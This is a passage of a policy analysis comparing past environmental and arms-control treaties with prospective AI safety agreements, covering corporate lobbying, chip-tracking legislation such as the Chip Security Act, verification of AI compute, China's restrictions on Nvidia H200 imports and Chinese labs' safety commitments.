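Governments agreed to cut HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Congress passed a law to cut American HFC use in December 2020, and Donald Trump signed it. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. With 96 senators voting, it needed 64. The manufacturers wanted this climate treaty, and 21 Republicans voted for it. American companies already had to meet similar limits at home, and they would eventually have lost export markets if the US had stayed out, because the amendment bars trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033.

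### Companies that left the climate lobby

The Kyoto Protocol received no such support. Soon after governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, more than 40 companies and business associations founded the Global Climate Coalition to resist limits on greenhouse gases. Oil and coal companies dominated it. They stressed the uncertainty of the science and the cost of acting, much as DuPont had over CFCs, and they helped keep binding targets out of the 1992 UN climate convention.

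The coalition then began to lose members. BP's American subsidiary left in October 1996, and in May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, called for precautionary action on climate change. Insurance companies, which would have to pay for more storm damage, were already calling for a strong treaty. According to Falkner, this split helped the governments that wanted binding targets, because the oil companies could no longer claim to speak for all of business.

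Browne's speech had no visible effect on the Senate, which voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution two months later, in July 1997. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that limited rich countries' emissions without committing developing countries to specific limits. American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway. It required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and set no such targets for China or India. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

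Shell also quit the coalition in 1998, and Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed between December 1999 and February 2000. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and the coalition closed the next year. The coalition had lost its members, but the United States was still outside the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before its limits applied, and no senator voted against it, so senators' demand for commitments from developing countries does not fully explain their opposition to Kyoto. The exemption probably mattered much more in 1997 because Kyoto would have cost American companies and consumers far more, which made competition from exempt countries a bigger worry.

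BP, Shell and Ford could do less for Kyoto than DuPont had done for Montreal. When DuPont said that substitutes were possible, governments could believe it, and its customers knew that their supply of CFCs would end. BP could announce an investment in solar power, but it could not replace the coal in American power stations. Falkner concludes that no company or group of companies had the technological power in climate politics that DuPont and the chemical industry had over ozone. Companies that sold alternatives, such as wind turbine makers, were small and had little money for lobbying.

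### The 2009 climate bill

American companies made a more serious attempt to support a climate law in 2007. Ten companies, including DuPont, BP, General Electric and Duke Energy, joined four environmental groups to form the US Climate Action Partnership. They asked Congress for a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The companies and environmental groups had already agreed on a compromise, as trade officials had wanted the chip and computer industries to do.

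The House passed a bill along these lines, the Waxman–Markey bill, by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. To win support, its sponsors planned to give away most of the permits at first. Electricity companies were to receive about 35% of them and oil refiners only about 2%. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership, and the two oil companies complained that the proposals treated parts of their business unfairly. They had supported a climate law in general but objected once Congress decided who would pay. Democratic leaders gave up on the bill that July without a Senate vote.

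Companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of this lobbying in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. They first estimated how much each listed company stood to gain or lose, using share prices and an online market in which people bet on whether a cap-and-trade law would pass. For example, if the odds of passage rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1% more than expected, investors would seem to believe that the law's passage would cost the company about 10% of its value. Meng and Rode then compared these estimates with the companies' lobbying records.

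Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that companies expecting to lose from the climate bill lobbied more effectively than companies expecting to gain. The study's model implies that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Multiplied by the climate damage the bill would have prevented, that 13-point drop represents an expected loss to society of $60 billion.

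This result qualifies the idea that divided companies cancel each other out. Two equally large groups can lobby on opposite sides and still leave a bill less likely to pass, perhaps because opponents need to stop it only once. But the 13 points come from a model of how companies decide what to spend, since nobody could observe the same bill without lobbying. Even without lobbying, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations for its defeat: the Democrats lost the Senate majority they needed to end debate, Barack Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing.

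Meng and Rode also concluded that Congress could have improved the bill's chances by choosing more carefully which companies got free permits. A free permit is a side payment in Putnam's sense, and it helps most when it goes to a company that could otherwise oppose the bill effectively. The refiners' share may have been too small to prevent their opposition. Their departure doesn't prove that it was, because the bill was already in trouble by February 2010 and they had less to lose by leaving.

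A government that tries to buy off opponents also has to know who they are. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021), in *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*, assembled the largest set of records of American companies' public political activity for and against climate action. They found that most of the corporate opposition came from outside the industries with the highest emissions, and they attribute this to supply chains. A company may emit little itself but buy materials that take a lot of energy to make, or sell most of its products to coal mines and power stations. Limits on its suppliers' or customers' emissions then threaten its profits.

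The finding is based on the number of opponents, not their influence, and far more companies are outside the high-emitting industries than inside them. Still, it helps explain why corporate opposition continued after a few oil companies defected. In the ozone case, users faced a modest increase in the price of one ingredient. A carbon limit would have raised energy costs for nearly everyone, and for some industries much more than others.

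### Whether any AI company is in DuPont's position

DuPont's support was valuable because the company made a large share of the restricted product, earned only a small part of its money from that product, and had the prospect of selling a more profitable replacement. No AI company matches DuPont on all three.

| Company | Position in its market | Business at risk | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
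| DuPont in 1986 | About a quarter of the world's CFCs | About 2% of revenue | Known chemicals, roughly five years from sale |
| Nvidia | Largest seller of advanced AI chips | Most of its revenue | Chips that inspectors can monitor |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Two of several leading labs | Nearly all of their revenue | A reliably safe way to build stronger models, if one exists |
| Google | One of several leading labs | Part of a much larger business | The same |

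Anthropic resembles DuPont in having broken with much of its industry, in its case by asking for a slowdown. But DuPont could name the chemicals it expected to sell and estimate when they would be ready. No lab can yet name a training method that would make a much more capable model safe, or say when it will have one, so for now a lab that supports a slowdown is offering to sell less, which is closer to what BP did. Google could better afford a restriction because it has other income, but it also uses AI to protect its search business from competitors.

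Nvidia may be the better candidate, despite its opposition to new rules. If an agreement allowed large data centres to use only chips that can prove where they are and record how much training they do, operators would have to replace many of their older chips, and the first company with approved replacements would profit. Nvidia could then gain from a strict standard much as DuPont gained from the end of CFCs. It has rejected built-in kill switches, but it has also developed optional software that estimates where its chips are. The potential profit would give Nvidia a reason to support monitoring, but not a limit on training, because customers who train less need fewer chips.

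The comparison has a deeper weakness. A refrigerator with a different chemical inside kept food just as cold, but the ability that customers and governments want from an AI model may be the same ability that makes it dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal attack them, so removing the danger may mean removing part of the product. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, whereas a country that kept training AI while others stopped might gain a large one. And American officials could expect to benefit from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an AI pause because he thought China would not join it.

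Other parts of the ozone case may be easier to copy. DuPont backed international controls when it expected strict rules at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. The bills now before Congress could have a similar effect on American labs if the labs come to believe one will pass. A lab facing a limit that applied only in the United States would have good reason to lobby for an agreement that also covered Chinese labs. So far the threat of domestic rules is much weaker than it was in 1987, when the EPA was working to a court deadline and 80 senators had voted for deep cuts.

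A modest agreement might also help create the missing alternative. If governments required independent tests before labs could train larger models, the labs would have a commercial reason to spend more on making models that pass. Dugoua's evidence suggests companies respond to such incentives when they expect the rules to last. It does not show that the labs would succeed, since chemists in 1987 were adapting molecules they already understood.

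The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join. Governments could likewise agree to allow advanced chip sales only to members of an AI safety agreement. But the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so it has less left to threaten. To persuade China to join, it would probably have to offer to relax those controls, which Nvidia would welcome and Anthropic would oppose.

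A government that won over the labs might also find that most of its opponents were in other industries. If AI follows the pattern that Cory and colleagues found, resistance to a limit on training would come from server makers, data-centre builders, electricity companies that had planned for data centres' demand, and software companies that rely on better models every few months. Few of these firms have taken a public position on a slowdown, and most would have no reason to until they could see from a draft agreement what they would lose.

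## Whether a government can verify what unwilling firms do: evidence from arms control

Even if every important company accepted an AI safety agreement, other countries would want to check that the companies complied. Most of the evidence would be inside data centres, laboratories and chip factories that those companies own. Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a plant that makes pesticides or vaccines can sometimes make weapons too. In the 1990s the American chemical industry helped write the rules that opened its plants to international inspectors. American drug companies opposed a similar plan for their plants, and in 2001 the US government rejected it.

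### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. An international organisation can send inspectors to any of the 193 members, either on a routine visit or to investigate an accusation (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Many routine visits are to commercial plants, because some inks and pesticides share ingredients with mustard gas and nerve agents.

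The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main American lobby, worked with the negotiators for more than a decade. Companies let governments rehearse inspections in working plants to find out what inspectors did and didn't need to see. The final rules are fairly lenient as a result. For plants that make the most common of the listed chemicals, inspectors must give five days' notice and can stay no longer than 24 hours. Companies can keep them away from equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty.

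The industry had good reasons to want a treaty. Western suppliers had provided ingredients and equipment for the poison gas Iraq used in the 1980s, and chemical makers did not want the public to associate them with such weapons. Most of the affected American plants would only have to fill in forms. Members also had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that did not join, which the association said could cost American companies $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, so lost sales probably mattered less to it than reputation.

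The Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. With that margin, the treaty might well have failed if chemical companies had opposed it. But their support was not enough on its own. They had supported it just as firmly in September 1996, when the Clinton administration withdrew it from a vote because Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had publicly opposed it. By April, Dole had changed his mind and Clinton had given Republican leaders written assurances. The United States was also already destroying its own chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do the same.

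Congress then limited the inspections. The law it passed in October 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no country that right. Inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad. If a company won't let inspectors in, American officials have to get a search warrant. These limits came more from senators who distrusted the convention than from the chemical industry. They also made the convention less useful to the United States, because any other member could claim the same exemptions.

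After Congress passed the law, the Commerce Department took another 14 months to issue its rules. International inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The companies had been willing to admit inspectors, but delays in Congress and the executive branch kept the United States from fulfilling part of its promise for those three years.

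### Why drug companies kept them out

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues point out that it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. Under the draft the chairman circulated in 2001, countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, and inspectors would visit some of them at random and could investigate suspected violations.

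The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which lobbies for large drug companies, accepted investigations of specific accusations but opposed random visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe it has spent years improving, and a visitor who took a few cells could grow more. Visitors might also contaminate a sterile production line, and news of an investigation could frighten customers even if inspectors found nothing. The companies doubted that the visits would achieve much, because a country could grow anthrax in the same tanks it used for vaccines and clean them before anyone arrived.

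The negotiators tried to meet these objections by letting the host government decide how much its visitors could see, but each concession made a visit less likely to uncover a weapon. The Bush administration rejected the text on July 25, 2001, saying that the protocol would not catch cheats and would still put military and commercial secrets at risk.

Wasil and colleagues attribute the American refusal to concerns about proprietary information. The companies made that argument, but it is hard to know how much it mattered, because the government had its own secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory in Nevada and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research. Random visits might have led inspectors to similar projects. The new administration was also sceptical of treaties in general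 and had rejected the Kyoto Protocol only months before. European drug companies had raised many of the same objections as American ones, yet the European Union's governments supported the text. The industry's opposition was probably one of several reasons that would each have been enough for the United States to reject it.

Chemical companies also had more to lose than drug companies if talks failed. Without a treaty, they could lose customers abroad, whereas drug companies could carry on as before without a protocol. By Putnam's reasoning, drug companies would therefore have accepted few agreements.

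### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without entering a company's premises. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on an international network of 300 stations that detect the sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). These stations work without the cooperation of any weapons laboratory.

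The American laboratories mattered because only their scientists could say whether old warheads would still work without explosive tests. The government owned Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but contractors ran them. To win the laboratories' support, Clinton promised them a programme of computer simulations and experiments costing about $4.5 billion a year, a side payment in Putnam's sense. Their directors accepted the treaty on those terms. But when senators questioned them in October 1999, the directors said they could not be certain that the programme would succeed. Six days later the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51.

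The directors' doubts gave wavering senators a reason to vote no, but they were hardly decisive. Republican leaders had scheduled the vote at short notice, many senators doubted that anyone could detect very small explosions, and only four Republicans voted for the treaty. The United States nevertheless conducted no explosive tests for the next 25 years, because successive presidents saw no need for one.

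A slowdown in AI would raise a similar question for the frontier labs. Senators would want to know whether the country could stay safe with weaker models than it might otherwise have, and they would probably have to ask the people who build the models, who may honestly be unsure.

### A promise that security firms stopped

In December 2013 the United States accepted a new export control on "intrusion software", programs that break into computers while avoiding detection. It did so as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls by consensus. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

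The Bureau of Industry and Security, which now also enforces the controls on AI chips, proposed a rule to put this into effect in May 2015. Security firms replied that the rule would cover much of their ordinary work. People who protect computers need much the same knowledge as people who break into them, so an engineer who found a flaw might need a licence before explaining it to a colleague abroad. Google expected to need thousands of licences. The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and 125 members of the House signed a letter of concern.

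The bureau dropped its draft, and in March 2016 the government announced that it would reopen the agreement. In 2017 the other members agreed to exempt work on fixing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the United States had accepted the control.

This was involuntary defection. The government meant to keep its promise and had the legal power to, but could not put a workable rule into effect over the objections of the firms it would bind. No legislature voted and no company had a formal veto. The firms succeeded largely because they understood the rule's consequences better than the officials who wrote it. They also seem to have been right, since the other members accepted the exemptions. Negotiators could have learned most of this before 2013 if they had consulted security firms as thoroughly as an earlier generation had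 consulted chemical makers.

### What inspectors would need from AI companies

AI labs have the drug companies' problem in an extreme form. A frontier model's parameters are stored in files, and anyone who copied them would have the whole product. A lab could also use the same data centre to train a permitted model or a forbidden one, just as a factory can use the same tanks to make vaccines or anthrax.

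Chips are a better subject for inspection. They don't multiply, and only a few factories in the world can make the best ones. Inspectors could therefore follow them much as nuclear inspectors follow uranium. Under the nuclear treaties that Baker studied, countries declare their nuclear material, inspectors verify the amounts, and intelligence agencies look for secret sites. An equivalent system for AI would make different demands on each kind of company:

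- **Chipmakers** would report every advanced chip and its first buyer. They might also have to build in a way for the chip to prove what and where it is.
- **Server makers and cloud companies** would report where the chips went next, and would let inspectors into data centres to count them.
- **Frontier labs** would have to show what the chips had been doing, which means opening records of their training runs to someone they trust.

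Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the form of verification that would demand the most from chipmakers. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that could confirm what the chip had done or block what the rules forbid. China would have no reason to trust such a device if Nvidia designed and made it alone, so an international body would have to approve the design and watch the production line. It would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, it would catch at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones about 63% of the time, but it would miss a batch of 100 about nine times out of ten. Sampling therefore protects much better against a large secret cluster than against a small theft.

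Chipmakers would have commercial reasons to resist. Aarne and Petrie note that chipmakers hurry to release new products and usually compromise on security testing as a result. A design that rival governments had to approve would take longer. The added cost would be a smaller obstacle, and Aarne and Petrie think that even an overhead of 10% of a chip's cost need not be prohibitive.

Companies have accepted intrusive inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years outside a factory in Magna, Utah, owned by Hercules, an American maker of rocket motors. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Hercules sold its motors to the Pentagon, so it could hardly refuse. A frontier lab with millions of private customers would be in a stronger position to refuse, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

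Baker is cautiously optimistic that AI inspections could become no harder than nuclear ones, and roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections. Researchers would first have to develop ways for inspectors to confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model or its data. Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the two superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before allowing them for long-range missiles, which mattered more. If AI inspections follow the same pattern, a modest system for locating chips could be a sensible start, even if inspectors learned nothing about training from it.

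### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering such a system for American exports. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require Nvidia and other chipmakers, before they export advanced chips, to have a way of verifying where the chips are.

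The bill leaves the method fairly open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting the buyer's premises, accepting a company's signed statement, or having the chip signal its location when it comes online. These differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler can sign a false statement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excludes consumer devices, which spares Apple and Qualcomm. The draft also forbids any feature that would weaken a chip's security or disable the chip without due process.

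The industry first argued that the technology was not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill, replies that trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before the law takes effect, but oppose the law that would put tracking into use. It adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two people told Reuters that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres.

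Nvidia seems to have privately agreed with the bill's supporters that its requirements could be met. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's technical staff had reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but the prototypes and Nvidia's later products support his account.

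The security firms' complaints about the 2015 rule were largely justified, while the chip industry's complaint about feasibility looks much weaker. A government that has to rely on companies for technical advice may not be able to tell a justified complaint from a weak one in time. Having a member who could discuss chip design with Nvidia's engineers helped Congress.

Nvidia has a more serious objection to controls that could switch a chip off. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a kill switch or backdoor would help hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether the H20, which it was then allowed to sell in China, contained either. A buyer in Beijing or Riyadh may well choose a Huawei chip over one that the US government can disable. The present bill avoids kill switches, but Nvidia has reason to suspect that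 stricter rules will follow. Reuters reported that Foster originally wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

Nvidia became more cooperative in the autumn of 2026. In May 2025, Jensen Huang had said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits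 (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

The timing suggests that the Megaspeed scandal and the threat of legislation changed Nvidia's mind, much as the threat of American law helped change DuPont's. The new policy is still narrow, since Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as a single large training run may use. Nvidia can also withdraw the policy whenever it likes, which it could not do with a law.

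The Chip Security Act may soon become law. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, and it is probably one of the three that Tim Scott approved on December 3.

Even then, the act would provide only part of the verification a safety agreement needs. It would help Washington find chips that had left the country, but it would not let Beijing check a data centre in Texas. A chip's location also doesn't show whether the chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

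### Checks that work without the chipmaker

In the invented case of countries A and B, A's chipmaker could wreck a deal by withholding its sales records only because B had no other way to look for hidden clusters. If B has other checks that are good enough, the chipmaker is no longer a veto player.

| Check | Whose help it needs | Could it work if the chipmaker refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding very large data centres | None, with satellites and intelligence agencies | Yes |
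| Counting chips as factories make them | Manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung | Yes, if their governments agree |
| Counting chips in a known data centre | The data centre's owner | Yes |
| Reading records of a training run | The lab or its cloud company | Yes |
| Locating a chip by its signals | The chipmaker and the chip's user | Not reliably |
| Having the chip record or limit its own training | The chipmaker | No |

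A chip can be located by timing its replies to a trusted server, but this method depends on the chipmaker. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. If a company in Singapore had secretly sent the chip to Shenzhen, more than 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites a former engineer who expects this method to identify the country a chip is in, though it could hardly distinguish Shenzhen from neighbouring Hong Kong.

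The smuggler could cheat by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in place of the missing chip. To prevent this, the chip has to sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the chipmaker has to confirm which keys are genuine. Chips that never go online cannot reply. For those, the Center for AI Safety notes that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits, which would still require inspectors to visit the buyer.

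Outside checks work best on large computing sites. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 advanced chips need around 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use. A country could hardly hide the power lines and cooling plant from satellites. But at Barnett's low estimate of progress, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in a little over four years. Those would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can use without attracting attention. Inspectors would then depend far more on signals from the chips, and therefore on the chipmaker.

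## Whether China and the European Union can commit their firms more reliably

China seems better able than the United States to hold its firms to a promise, because a Chinese lab that turned inspectors away against the government's wishes would be defying the Communist Party, which few Chinese companies have dared to do. But Tsebelis's reasoning about veto players suggests that when few people have to consent to a change of policy, a government can drop a promise quickly as well as carry it out quickly. The European Union has the opposite difficulty. It can take years to agree on a rule because so many governments and institutions have a say, and most of them have to agree again before anyone can undo it.

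### Who decides in China

China's formal process for ratifying treaties is much like that of other countries. The State Council, China's cabinet, handles negotiations and can approve routine agreements itself. The standing committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify important ones, including any that conflict with Chinese law.

In practice, the Communist Party's leaders decide first. The party's seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, headed by Xi Jinping, is the most powerful body in the country, and the legislature's committee nearly always approves what the party leaders want. The legislators have occasionally balked. In April 1999 a measure to allow a fuel tax fell one vote short, though they passed it six months later. On treaties, the committee tends to follow the diplomats' timetable. It ratified the Paris Agreement on September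 3, 2016, the day Xi and Barack Obama jointly announced that their countries were joining. A foreign negotiator who has Xi's agreement has little reason to fear that the committee will reject a treaty, as the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban.

Several agencies could then make companies comply. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers chatbots and similar services before companies offer them to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the electronics industry, the National Development and Reform Commission directs large investments, and the customs service controls what enters the country. The registration rules date from 2023 and don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Like the United States, China would therefore need a new rule to limit training, but it could write one much faster.

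Chinese regulators can also be harsh with companies that displease them. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the month before. Unlike Anthropic, which took its own government to court in 2026, Ant did not sue. It spent the next few years reorganising its business to satisfy the regulators.

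### The H200 chips that China kept out

China used its power over companies again in 2026, this time to keep out chips that its own AI developers wanted to buy. The US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips according to Stan, or 100,000 according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

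In December 2025, soon after Donald Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to China, Chinese officials started asking companies how many they needed. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* collects the arguments people in China were making about whether to buy them. An employee of a Chinese cloud company said the H200 was commercially the best choice, because domestic chips had only caught up with the much weaker H20. Xiang Ligang, a well-known technology commentator, replied that the United States could approve sales one day and ban them the next, and that the chips might contain backdoors. One option before the government was to let companies buy more H200s if they also bought more Chinese chips.

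In January 2026 Chinese customs officials said Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy them unless they had to. A person who had heard the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion. But that same month the government let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

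Few of those chips had arrived by the autumn. China was admitting them case by case, and James reported in August that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives the later figures in this table.

| What the figure counts | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
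| The most that US licences allowed | Roughly 750,000 to 1 million |
| Orders China approved in January | About 400,000 |
| Total that China was reportedly willing to admit in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Chips that each of several large internet companies had received by November | About 10,000 |

Chinese chipmakers gained from the restrictions. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). American export controls caused some of Nvidia's decline, so China's own policy doesn't explain the whole shift. But MERICS points out that even uncertainty about imports helps Chinese chipmakers, because smaller companies stop waiting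 and buy Chinese chips.

Model developers bore the cost. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Engineers told Asia Society researchers that Huawei's processors were roughly two generations behind the leading chips (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

China's industry is therefore split between chipmakers and labs, as America's is, but each side wants the opposite of its American counterpart. Huawei benefits when trade in chips stops, while the labs want more of it. Alibaba is on both sides, since it trains models that run well on Nvidia's chips and also owns T-Head, which made 7% of the AI processors shipped in China in early 2026.

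The Chinese government overruled some of its biggest companies on a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars, without a new law and apparently without a lawsuit. This is good evidence that it could keep a promise that its companies disliked. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a slowdown, because keeping out American chips served the leadership's existing goal of making China self-sufficient, whereas a limit on training would hold back labs those leaders want to succeed.

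The companies also found ways around the restrictions. Small numbers of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Foreign governments would find it hard to base an agreement on rules of this kind. Chinese officials often steer companies through "window guidance", informal instructions that they don't publish. Most of what outsiders know about the H200 policy comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and in January even Chinese companies were unsure whether the ban was permanent. The policy then changed several times within the year. If the government enforced a safety agreement in the same way, it could stop complying by holding another round of meetings, and other countries might not find out for months.

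### What Chinese companies and leaders have promised

Chinese labs have signed many of the same kinds of pledges as American ones. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none had published the safety framework it promised by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five of the other 17 signatories had not published one either. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies Shanghai AI Lab, a state-supported lab outside that group, as a partial exception because it published its own plan for reducing risks along with its test results.

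In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously and be more open about them, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

The companies have not been very open since. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and for nine by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run tests and kept the results private. The count gives minor releases the same weight as flagship models and includes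 years before anyone had made these promises, so it probably makes the developers' recent conduct look worse than it is.

On November 4, 2026, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others issued a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention's eight measures include security and user protection, but others are about connecting different companies' agents and putting agents to work in factories. A pledge that a ministry's institute helped to write may carry more weight in China than a voluntary pledge would in the United States, because companies can guess that the ministry will notice who ignores it.

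DeepSeek went further on December 3 by publishing a summary of its policy on severe risks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how the company will sort its unreleased models into three levels for each risk:

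- **L1** models are less capable than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release them after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2** models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. An internal committee has to approve the release of their weights.
- **L3** models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if tests show a comfortable margin of safety.

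DeepSeek will test models without the filters it uses on its own website, which makes sense because those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. The levels are a weak point because they depend on what competitors have released. A model that counts as L2 in December could drop to L1 in March with the same abilities if another company had released a stronger open model. The committee's members also work for DeepSeek, although it can invite outside experts.

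China's leaders have been friendlier to AI safety in principle than to American proposals for it. At the White House in September, Xi said that countries must ensure AI "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's wish to leave AI alone. Yet days before the visit, Stan reported that Beijing had dismissed the American labs' proposed slowdown as fearmongering. A country that is behind can favour human control and still suspect that the countries ahead want to stop the race while they are winning. In July, China also launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as offering poorer countries a share in the technology.

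### Checking what China's firms do

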